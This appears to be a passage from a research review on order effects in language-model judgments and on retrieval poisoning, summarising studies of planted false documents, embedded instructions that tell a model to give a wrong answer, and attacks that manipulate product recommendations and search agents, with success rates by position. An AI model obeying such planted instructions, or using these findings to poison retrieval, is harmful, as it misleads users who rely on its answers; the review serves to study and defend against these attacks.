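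The model's earlier replies may have contributed. When the user was at fault, the evidence against them tended to come late, after the model might already have taken their side. One small Llama model told a user who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong, and that reply stayed in the conversation. But the simulated user also rephrased the story, so the change in wording may have contributed too.

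In other sequential tasks, models show recency. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Gemini and GPT models repeatedly chose between options and saw the payoffs. They based their choices almost entirely on the latest payoff, whereas people drew on a longer stretch of experience. Lei and Cooper found that a contradictory data point did more lasting damage when it came late, because fewer supporting points followed it. Reordering the same points also changed their models' final predictions, but not those of a standard statistical method.

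### Specialists who see a patient in different orders

Earlier conclusions can also come from other agents. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the diagnosis of a child who developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection. Medical specialties disagree about whether an infection can cause such symptoms. Language models played a pediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, who all wrote in a shared medical record over 16 consultations. The researchers arranged the specialists in six orders and scored the pediatrician's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10.

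The pediatrician's belief depended on the order in which the specialists saw the child. Rheumatologists, who considered an infectious cause plausible, had the most influence when they saw the child early. The researchers asked about beliefs separately from the simulated conversation, so the answers could not act as commitments in it, but the specialists' notes could. Early notes strongly influenced later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding the notes reduced the effect.

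Moore and colleagues ran each order only three times. The order also changed the evidence, because a laboratory result existed only if one of the agents had requested the test. The experiment therefore does not isolate an order effect. This dependence is realistic, however, since an agent's early conclusions can determine what it looks for next.

### One strong result among nine neutral ones

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, isolated the effect of position more carefully. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell, and summaries of ten experiments. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The researchers put the strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the others in the same order, and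 asked the models for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

They measured the effect in decibans, a logarithmic scale for odds. The difference between two beliefs is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{odds}_2}$$

so 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten, and 1 deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. The table shows how much higher a model's belief was with the strong result in first place than on average in the other three places. The last column applies that difference to a belief of 50 percent. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities.

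| Model | Difference in decibans | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, numerical output only | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
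| Ibis0 with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Four models showed primacy and two showed a slight preference for later positions. Writing out reasoning before answering shifted the order effect toward recency by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This removed most of Qwen3's primacy and turned Ibis0's into slight recency. The estimate for Qwen3 is imprecise, so the finding relies mainly on Ibis0.

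These effects are small. On the same scale, the primacy effect that Fitch measured with ten prompt templates ranges from about 1.5 to 7.7 decibans. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Fitch moved two competing recommendations with each swap, while Igoe and colleagues moved one result among neutral ones.

Igoe and colleagues also gave the models pairs of conflicting results, in both orders. They averaged the two orders to test whether a model's response to the pair matched its responses to the separate results. The mismatch was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. A model can therefore misjudge conflicting evidence even after averaging removes the order effect.

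### Asch's lists of adjectives

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people form an impression of someone from a list of adjectives. The first adjectives influenced them most, so a person seemed better when the favourable traits came first. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted the experiment to job candidates and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative traits, but one had the positive traits listed first and the other had the negative traits listed first.

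In one test, the models saw both candidates and chose which to interview. In the other, they rated each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which each candidate was chosen or rated higher.

| Model | Chosen: positive first | Chosen: negative first | Rated higher: positive first | Rated higher: negative first | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
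| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused to choose between candidates with identical traits. GPT-4o usually chose the candidate whose positive traits came first, as Asch's results would suggest. But when all three models rated the candidates separately, they more often favoured the one whose positive traits came last. This recency effect in a single final judgment contradicts both Asch's finding and the 1992 model's prediction for a simple task.

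Hämäläinen suggests that training a model to predict the next word may give nearby words more influence. In the rating prompt, the last traits came immediately before the answer. This explanation does not account for GPT-4o's opposite preference in the choice test, though that test required comparing two lists. The effect had a clear direction, but GPT-4o and Claude gave most pairs equal ratings.

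### Models as jurors

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other. Another model had rated the strength of each item, and its ratings agreed moderately with those of 35 people who checked a sample.

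Cheng and colleagues report that all six models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They call this a primacy bias, whereas most mock-jury experiments found a recency effect.

Only the verdicts after the third round can show an order effect, because until then the models in the two conditions have seen different evidence. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases after one round of the prosecution's best evidence and in 22 percent after one round of its weakest. A perfect Bayesian would also convict more often after the stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which fits poorly with their explanation that the models discount later evidence.

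*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also reports "sticky early impressions" in simulated jurors, who always learned the background of a case before hearing the defendant's statement. Because the order never varied, jurors who kept their early impressions might have been responding to the strength of the background evidence rather than to the fact that it came first.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges. Other models wrote the parties' arguments, which were presented in random order. The strongest advocate model beat the weakest in 63 to more than 90 percent of cases, depending on the model judging. If a judge always chose the party listed first, every advocate would win about half the time, so apparent resistance to persuasion can reflect position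 bias instead of good judgment.

### Models as debate judges

It is hard to test whether a model favours the last debater, because later speakers can answer earlier ones. *Debatrix* (2024) reports that GPT-4, judging debates between four teams, always chose one of the last two to speak, usually the last. This could reflect a strong recency effect or the last team's advantage of rebutting the others without being rebutted itself. Rearranging the speeches would not solve the problem, because some would then reply to arguments that nobody had yet made.

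In simulated debates, agents can respond afresh each time the speaking order changes. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debated in all six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents' early attitudes leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared. A longer exchange may weaken the advantage of speaking first, although these agents were debaters, not outside judges.

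Some position biases in debate judges depend on the order of the answers rather than the order of the arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo and human judges had similar preferences for answers in certain positions. Such preferences can still be large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged which of two summaries was better, and swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs.

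### How the results compare with human predictions

The table sets the main results beside what the 1992 model predicts for people in a similar task.

| Experiment | When the model answered | Prediction for people | Result in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query timing, Cekinmez and colleagues | During or after the evidence | Depends on timing | Opposite to people |
| Old Bailey trials, Cheng and colleagues | After each round | Recency | Reported primacy |
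| Specialist consultations, Moore and colleagues | Between consultations | Recency, weaker in a long series | Early rheumatologists had most influence |
| One strong result, Igoe and colleagues | At the end | Primacy if simple, no effect if complex | Slight primacy to slight recency |
| Adjectives rated separately, Hämäläinen | At the end | Primacy | Recency |
| Four-team debates, *Debatrix* | At the end | Recency if complex | Recency |

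The Old Bailey and adjective results are the opposite of the predictions for humans, as a complete reversal would require, but other results do not fit a complete reversal. The models that read two contradictory health pages answered only at the end and showed primacy, while the models in the payoff games responded step by step and showed recency. These experiments differ in much more than when the models answered, so they do not show whether timing causes the reversal. A direct test would use the same evidence throughout and delete the earlier answers from half of the conversations.

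The finding that newer models have stronger biases is also hard to reconcile with two other results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed little or no position effect in the biology test, and Xiao and Yu detected none in most models that received all the documents at once. But neither experiment compared models with their predecessors or asked for judgments partway through the evidence, so newer models may still be less likely than older ones to change answers they have already given.

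## What a planted document gains from its position

A planted document is one that an attacker has written or altered so that a system will retrieve it. The attacker usually wants the system to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, and the attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which it does. The document's presence in the context can be enough to mislead the model. Its position among the other documents may add to its influence, and it may also have displaced a document with the right answer.

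### Presence, position and crowding out

The experiment with two contradictory health pages allows a rough comparison of these three effects. With only the correct page in the prompt, the six models that Han and colleagues tested were right 91.6 percent of the time on average. Adding the incorrect page in a random order would lower this to about 77 percent, the average of the two orders. Putting the incorrect page first lowers accuracy by about 5.5 more points. Removing the correct page as well lowers it by about another 29 points, to 42.5 percent.

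The table gives the same three steps for each model, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Model | Adding the incorrect page in random order | Putting it first | Removing the correct page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.2 | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 15.5 | 3.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 1.1 | 45.0 |

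Position had the smallest of the three effects in every model, and crowding out the correct page had the largest. Qwen3.5-9B showed almost no order effect, but its performance dropped the most when the correct page was missing, so a model that weighs two pages evenly can still fail when it has only the wrong one.

Position looks less important when measured from a random order than it would to an attacker whose page was in the worse place. Moving the incorrect page from last place to first more than doubled the models' average loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the loss rose from 4 points to 19.

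The comparison also depends on having only one page on each side. Removing the correct page removed all the sound evidence, and an attacker would find that much harder to do in a context of ten passages. The incorrect pages were also ordinary web pages that happened to be wrong, and a document written to mislead a model might have more influence from any position.

Position can matter much more than it did with the health pages. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports how often misleading text lured six models into a wrong answer when the prompt also contained correct text. False passages did so in 3.9 percent of cases when the correct text came first and 38.1 percent when the false passage came first. In a random order the rate would average 21 percent, so putting the false passage first added another 17 points. All six models were lured more often when the false passage came first. With another kind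 of misleading text, the rate was below 2 percent in either order, so position made little difference.

In the *MisleadQA* prompts, as in the health experiment, the first text was also nearest the question, so its advantage could come from being first or from being close to the question.

### Attacks on a context of five documents

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested how position affects PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack that plants short false passages. The system gave the model five documents, one of them planted. The planted document normally ranked first because it closely resembled the question. When the researchers moved it to the middle, average attack success over three sets of questions fell from 59 percent to about 50 percent. The largest drop, about 15 percentage points, was on MS-MARCO, a set of questions from web searches.

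Zheng and colleagues compare this with the "lost in the middle" effect. The model was probably GPT-3.5-Turbo, since the success rates before the move nearly match those they report for it elsewhere. That model also had the most pronounced U-shaped curve in the 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues. But this comparison did not include the last position, so it cannot show the recovery at the end that a U shape requires.

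In another test on MS-MARCO, Zheng and colleagues reordered the retrieved documents by their similarity to one another, without dropping any. They report that reordering alone reduced attack success by 17 percent. Retrieving extra documents and keeping only the best five removed most of the planted ones and reduced success further, from 21 to 10 percent. In this test, keeping planted documents out helped more than ranking them lower.

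Zhurekbay, Liu and Li found no such effect in *DenialRAG* (2026). They tried one planted passage in each of the five possible positions among four clean ones, using 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Their planted passages asserted the wrong answer, named the correct one and argued against it.

| Place of the planted passage | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
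|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 92% |
| Second | 93% | 89% |
| Third | 94% | 89% |
| Fourth | 95% | 90% |
| Fifth | 93% | 93% |

With 100 questions, differences of one to four points could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with the same attack and the same number of passages, the attack succeeded 89 percent of the time against Mistral and 88 percent against Llama. Each figure is lower than any in the table for that model, which suggests that results can vary between repeated tests at least as much as they did between positions.

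That separate test varied the number of clean passages. With only the planted passage in the context, the attack succeeded on 87 percent of questions for Mistral and 86 percent for Llama. Adding 19 clean passages changed the rates to 93 and 83 percent. The clean passages gave almost no protection, even though Zhurekbay and colleagues had kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. In the health experiment, by contrast, including the correct page in the prompt made a large difference.

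### Ten or fifty documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest position effects. The paper proposes a defence, but it also includes results for three models without one. Shen and colleagues took search results from Google, sorted them by relevance, and replaced the text of one result with a false account supporting a wrong answer. They used 100 questions from RealtimeQA (a set about news events), 500 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 50 requests for a short biography.

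The table shows results with 50 documents in the context. The figures are accuracy under attack, so a lower number means the planted document did more harm. The figures for biographies are instead quality scores out of 100 from GPT-4o, which also judged the other answers.

| Model | Task | No attack | Planted first | Planted 25th | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 67.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
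| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 60.8 | 55.8 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 64.2 | 49.6 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 69.0 | 69.6 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RealtimeQA | 62.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Natural Questions | 55.0 | 52.0 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 60.8 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Biographies | 67.9 | 68.9 | 52.5 | 37.9 |
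| GPT-4o-mini | RealtimeQA | 71.0 | 45.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 65.4 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 71.8 | 42.4 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Biographies | 81.2 | 80.3 | 73.4 | 66.1 |

Mistral and Llama did worst on all four tasks when the planted document came last, which is a recency effect. On RealtimeQA, the planted document lowered Mistral's accuracy by 16 points when it came first and by 59 when it came last. GPT-4o-mini did worst on the three question sets when the planted document came first, but wrote its worst biographies when it came last. Using ten documents did not change which position was more harmful in any of the twelve comparisons.

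For Mistral and Llama, a false document in 25th place, in the middle, did more harm than at one end and less than at the other. For GPT-4o-mini, results on the questions differed little between 25th and last place. These findings don't fit the "lost in the middle" pattern, which would suggest that a false document does the least harm in the middle.

The planted text replaced a search result, so planting it first removed the most relevant result, while planting it last removed the least relevant one. This should make first place look more harmful than it is. Mistral and Llama nevertheless did worse when the planted text was last, so their recency effect may be stronger than measured. GPT-4o-mini's apparent primacy effect on the questions is less certain, because losing the most relevant result could account for some of it.

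Losing one good result could matter a great deal here, since few of the results were useful. On average, 26 percent of the documents for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31 percent for Natural Questions and 19 percent for TriviaQA. Adding the planted document without removing anything, or always removing the same result, would separate the effect of its position from the effect of displacing another result.

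### Embedded instructions

Shen and colleagues also planted documents that contained an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, rather than a false claim about the world. A model that follows such an instruction has not misjudged conflicting evidence, so the effect of the instruction's position is not quite an order effect.

In some models, position mattered more for embedded instructions than for false claims. With ten documents, Llama-3.2-3B's scores were 5 to 27 points lower when a false claim came last rather than first, and 23 to 47 points lower when an embedded instruction came last rather than first. For GPT-4o-mini's biographies, the gap between first and last place was 2 points with a false claim and 56 with an embedded instruction.

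Embedded instructions harmed GPT-4o-mini's question answering more when they came first or last among the documents than when they came in the middle. With 50 documents, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 30.2 percent when the instruction came first, 55.2 percent when it came 25th and 49.4 percent when it came last. The middle was also the least harmful position on RealtimeQA and TriviaQA.

Mistral, by contrast, was vulnerable mostly to instructions near the end. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA with ten documents, its accuracy was 51 percent whether the instruction came first or fifth, but 19 percent when it came last. GPT-4o's grading did not cause this difference, because multiple-choice answers do not need another model to judge them.

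Even with the same model and questions, the size of the position effect depended on the instruction's content. On RealtimeQA with 50 documents, Mistral's accuracy fell from 38.8 to 9.2 percent when an instruction to give the wrong answer was moved from first place to last. Shen and colleagues also tried a milder instruction to name both the right and the wrong answer, and moving it the same way lowered accuracy only from 39.0 to 33.4 percent.

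### Why the tests disagree

Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because two studies got opposite results on Natural Questions with slightly different versions of Mistral-7B. Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack succeeded at least 93 percent of the time in every position. In Shen and colleagues' ten-document experiment, a false claim placed first left Mistral's accuracy at about 56 percent, the same as without an attack, while one placed last lowered it to 41.6 percent.

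A likely reason for the flat result is the strength of the planted text. An attack that already succeeds more than 90 percent of the time leaves little room for a better position to help. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the argument against the correct answer, success on Natural Questions fell from 89 to 66 percent for Mistral and from 88 to 64 percent for Llama. Zheng and colleagues found their position effect with an attack about as strong as this weaker version. Testing the weaker version in all five positions would show whether the attack's strength explains the flat result, but Zhurekbay and colleagues varied the position of only the full version.

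Rearranging the text inside the planted passage without changing the content of its argument lowered success by 12 points, averaged over four models and three sets of questions. Moving the whole passage to other positions in the context changed success by at most 4 points.

The number of surrounding documents may also matter. In the tests with false claims, the gap between first and last place was larger with 50 documents than with ten for both Mistral and Llama on all four tasks. For Llama on TriviaQA, it grew from 9 points to 24. A context of five short passages may be too small to show much difference. The effect of length is uncertain, however, because changing the number of documents also changed which search result the planted text replaced.

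Shen and colleagues also repeated the false text inside the planted document, ten times for questions and three times for biographies. Repetition alone can sway a model, as the experiments on contested questions showed. When the ten copies came last, they formed a long block directly before the question, which may have influenced small models especially strongly, but the researchers did not vary position and repetition separately.

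The position of the question could explain why Mistral and Llama favoured late documents while the models in the health experiment favoured early ones. Shen and colleagues put the question after the documents, so in both experiments these models favoured the document nearest the question. GPT-4o-mini's results on the three question sets do not fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to position depends on the model and that Mistral-7B prioritises text near the end.

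The three attack studies also provide little evidence about how position affects the best current models. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested their attack on newer models, but only with documents in the usual retrieved order. The attack succeeded on 31 to 44 percent of questions for GPT-5.5, depending on the question set, so changing the planted document's position could have raised or lowered the success rate. Success rates for the same model also varied widely by type of attack, from 38 to 76 percent across five single-document attacks on Natural Questions.

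### One planted passage or several

Each of the three studies of position moved a single planted document. An attacker who plants several may not need any of them to be in a particular position, because together they can fill most of the context. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used PoisonedRAG to compare one planted passage per question with five, in a system that retrieved five passages. It tested Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from each of two sets. One of the sets was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

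| Question set | Planted passages | Wrong answers matching the attacker's | Cases in which one planted passage sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 60 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 91 |

For the last column, Dahal and Xiong took each case in which the attacker's answer had appeared and reran the question, keeping only one planted passage at a time. In nearly every case, at least one planted passage was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, was no safer. On HotpotQA, it gave the attacker's answer to 57 questions with one planted passage and 95 with five. A single passage was enough in 54 of the 57 cases and in all 95.

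A single planted passage can therefore be enough to produce the wrong answer, but planting more still raised the number of successes substantially. Some of the increase could come from repetition, and some from the loss of genuine passages, since five planted passages can take up all five places. The single-passage test gives some reason to think that the loss of genuine passages mattered more. Dahal and Xiong did not replace the planted passages they removed with genuine ones, and the wrong answer usually remained even though it was no longer repeated. But the increase could also come from the attacker having five chances to include a passage that is persuasive by itself.

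The researchers also wrote planted passages that were meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 27 of 311 HotpotQA questions, but only 7 of these cases depended on the combination. In 17, the planted passage alone was enough to produce the attacker's answer. Llama-3.1-70B had no cases that depended on the combination.

These counts probably overstate how often the attacks convinced the models. Dahal and Xiong counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When GPT-4o mini judged whether the model had endorsed the answer, the number of successes with one planted passage fell from 60 to 35 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions. The judge was uncertain about 9 of the HotpotQA responses.

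Zheng et al. and Zhurekbay et al. also counted successes by matching text. In the *DenialRAG* test, the planted passage contained both the right and the wrong answer, so a model that repeated both would count as fooled even if it rejected the wrong one. Counting such responses could have hidden a difference between positions in how often the model accepted the false claim.

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied the balance between planted and sound documents in 432 configurations of a retrieval system. Some configurations searched one database and others searched two copies of it, with planted documents in one or both. On average, planting documents in the second copy as well raised attack success by 6.2 percentage points, while adding a clean copy lowered it by 4.4 points. Changing the model that wrote the answer from Llama 4 Scout to OpenAI's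 gpt-oss-120b raised attack success by 16.9 points.

The clean copy supplied more sound passages to compete with the planted ones, but it also moved the highest-ranked planted document down about 1.7 places. Pereira and colleagues did not hold that rank fixed, so the 4.4-point change may reflect both less crowding out of sound passages and the planted document's less favourable position.

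## Whether an attacker can choose where a document lands

A planted document can do more harm in some positions than in others, but an outsider usually controls only the text of a page. The retriever determines whether the page reaches the model, and the reranker determines its position. Text added to sway the model can also change how well the page matches the question, so a page that would sway the model from within the prompt may never be included in it.

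In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed altered documents through all three stages of a system that recommended Amazon products. For each shopping query, the retriever passed ten product descriptions to a reranker, which passed the best five to a generator, which recommended three. The attacker altered one description to try to get the generator to recommend that product. The products compete for a place in the answer, but they do not disagree about a fact as two contradictory pages do.

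The researchers tested seven published attacks of three broad types. Instruction attacks add a fixed command addressed to the model. In rewriting attacks, another language model keeps revising the added text in response to the system's output. Gradient attacks use the model's internal weights to compute a string of tokens that favours the product. Each attack targeted products that originally ranked sixth or tenth, too low to reach the generator.

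### What each stage does to an altered document

Earlier tests of these attacks put the altered document directly into the generator's prompt. Yin and colleagues first added only a reranker, keeping the ten retrieved products fixed and altering the one in tenth place. Reranking raised attack success by 16.5 percentage points on average. The reranker was also a language model, so text written to sway the generator could sway the reranker too, and it moved the altered products up the list. Cutting the reranked list to five products reduced that gain by 4.6 points.

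They then tested the whole system, rebuilding the search index after each alteration. When the target had started in tenth place, 79.9 percent of the altered documents were still among the ten that the retriever returned. The table shows what happened to these documents in the later stages, averaged over two retrievers and all attacks of each type. The last column gives the final result for products that had started in sixth place.

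| Type of attack | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended, from sixth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 29.0% |
| Rewriting | 91.8% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 64.0% |
| Gradient | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

Instruction attacks lost the most documents at retrieval, because a fixed command is unrelated to the shopper's query and weakens the match. Rewriting attacks kept the description relevant. One of them matched the query so closely that adding retrieval raised its success rate, from 49.5 percent with a fixed list to 53.5 percent in the whole system.

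Most failures happened before a product reached the generator. The generator recommended three of the five products it received, so random selection would have given each a 60 percent chance. It recommended 82 percent of the rewritten products that reached it.

Gradient attacks succeeded only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the time even when Yin and colleagues skipped the reranker and gave the generator the altered product in tenth place. The researchers say these attacks fail before they reach the generator, but the attacks probably failed because they had little effect on this model.

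The researchers also conclude that earlier tests overstated the threat. That holds for products that started in tenth place, where the seven attacks succeeded on average 30.0 percent of the time with a fixed list and 22.7 percent in the whole system. For products that started in sixth place, the averages were nearly the same, at 32.9 and 33.1 percent, and the rewriting attacks did better in the whole system. Retrieval therefore offers less protection against a page that already ranks fairly well.

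The altered text may be easy to recognise with a detector trained for it. Three existing detectors each missed most of the attacks, so Yin and colleagues trained their own on altered and clean documents from 104 queries. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of flagged documents that are attacks, was 96.9 percent on equal numbers of altered and clean documents. With about nine clean documents for every altered one, as in the system itself, the score fell to 81.2 percent, and about 29 percent of the documents the detector flagged were clean.

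All of these results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, which did both the reranking and the generating. The researchers chose it partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. They also tested only shopping queries and gave the system only each product's title and bullet points. A real shop can also use ratings, reviews and sales, which an outsider cannot easily fake.

### Opposite preferences in two stages

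Yin and colleagues also tested whether the altered product's place in the list affected the reranker and the generator in the same way. In a list of ten products, they moved the altered one from sixth place to tenth, or from tenth to sixth, by swapping it with the product already there. They gave each list to the reranker and, separately, directly to the generator. The table averages the results for the instruction and rewriting attacks.

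| | Altered product sixth | Altered product tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker puts it in the top three | 45.6% | 68.8% |
| Generator recommends it | 51.9% | 42.9% |

For all four attacks, the reranker favoured the altered product when it came later, and the generator favoured it when it came earlier. Qwen3-8B did both jobs, so a fixed preference for early or late text cannot explain the reversal. The task or the wording of the prompt must have mattered. Moving the instructions similarly reversed the order effect in a small vision model.

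One product could benefit from both preferences, because the retriever sets the order in which the reranker sees the products, and the reranker sets the order for the generator. A product that the retriever puts tenth and the reranker moves to first would have a favourable place both times. An outsider would find this hard to arrange, since a page intended for tenth place drops out if it lands in eleventh. The experiment compared only two positions, so it does not show how first place affects a product at either stage.

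### How the layout of a page affects its rank

The position of text within a page can also affect the page's rank. Many systems use dense retrievers, which convert the question and each page into lists of numbers and score how similar they are in meaning. For 250 questions, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (*Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, 2025) built documents in which one sentence held the answer and no other sentence mentioned the subject. The retrievers consistently gave a document a lower score when that sentence came later. The published statistics show that the drop is reliable, but not how many places a page would lose in the ranking.

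Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, measured a similar effect as a change in rank. They inserted unrelated text into passages from a list of 100 search results and ranked the list again. The table shows how many places the altered passage fell on average.

| Ranking method | Unrelated text first | Unrelated text last |
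|---|---|---|
| Contriever, a dense retriever | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| monoT5, a reranker | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| BM25, which matches words | 18.1 | 18.1 |

With the two neural methods, a passage dropped far fewer places in the ranking if its relevant text stayed at the front. BM25 ignores word order, so the location of the unrelated text made no difference. The monoT5 result fits poorly with earlier work, cited in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, that found such rerankers robust to the position of the evidence.

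The same paper traces the bias of dense retrievers to their training examples. In MS MARCO, a widely used training set, the relevant text is usually near the start. Training on examples with that text spread evenly made the retrievers 56 to 87 percent less sensitive to position.

Retrievers biased toward early text may nevertheless score higher on standard benchmarks. On three of them, retrievers trained on early evidence averaged 0.393, compared with 0.345 for those with balanced training. The relevant text was mostly near the beginning in two of the three benchmarks, so a preference for early text helped. A developer who chose a retriever by score alone could end up with the more biased one.

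An attacker can therefore raise a page's rank somewhat by changing its layout, but honest authors can do the same, and many already put the main point first. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers also give higher scores to documents that are short, use the question's exact wording or mention its subject repeatedly. When they combined these features in a document that did not contain the answer, the retrievers ranked the document with the answer above it less than 10 percent of the time.

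Such methods push a page towards the top, but the top is not always the most harmful position. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a false document did the most damage to the answers of two of the three models when it came last in a list sorted by relevance. To land there, a page would have to be relevant enough for the retriever to return it but less relevant than everything else on the list. The attacker would need to know how the other pages score, and those pages can change.

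Some of the other pages may also belong to rival attackers. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated contests in which two to seven attackers promoted different wrong answers to the same question. The version of the PoisonedRAG attack that needs no access to the retriever succeeded 73.8 percent of the time on its own and 7.6 percent of the time in these contests. A score measuring how well its documents were retrieved fell from 97 to 10 percent, so rival documents had mostly displaced them before the generator saw them.

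Part of the fall in success is arithmetic, because if four attackers promote different answers and the system gives only one, their average success rate cannot exceed 25 percent. But the strongest method still succeeded in 57.7 percent of its contests, and some methods that were weaker alone beat stronger ones head to head. A high success rate without competing attackers is therefore a poor guide to whether a page will succeed against them.

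### Search agents and the top result

A search agent decides what to look up and which results to open, so rank can affect which pages it reads as well as how much it trusts them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and asked six models 587 questions that the models could not answer from training. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article, written for that question, at the top of the agent's first search results.

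| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost entirely in both conditions. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds, but they did not look further when the false article was present. GPT-5 made an average of 6.5 searches and page visits without it and 6.6 with it. A small group of people who used the same search tool were right 98 percent of the time without the false article and 93 percent with it.

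These drops cannot be attributed to rank alone, because Shah and Ozgur never put the false article lower in the results. They describe the influence of the top position as a hypothesis. The article's content could also explain the drops. No single true article contained the complete answer, so an agent had to combine several. The false article made detailed claims on exactly the right topic, so an agent might have preferred it even in fifth place.

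Xiao and Yu varied the order, and nine of their ten models gave more wrong answers when the wrong document was listed first. However, their agents could make only three searches or page visits.

Search rank had almost no effect on agents that do longer research. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source systems that search repeatedly and then write a report, each with three different models. Across 100 research tasks, the reports adopted the false conclusion 66.2 percent of the time when false documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5 percent when they were spread through the list and 64.5 percent when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than 6 percentage points for any combination of system and model.

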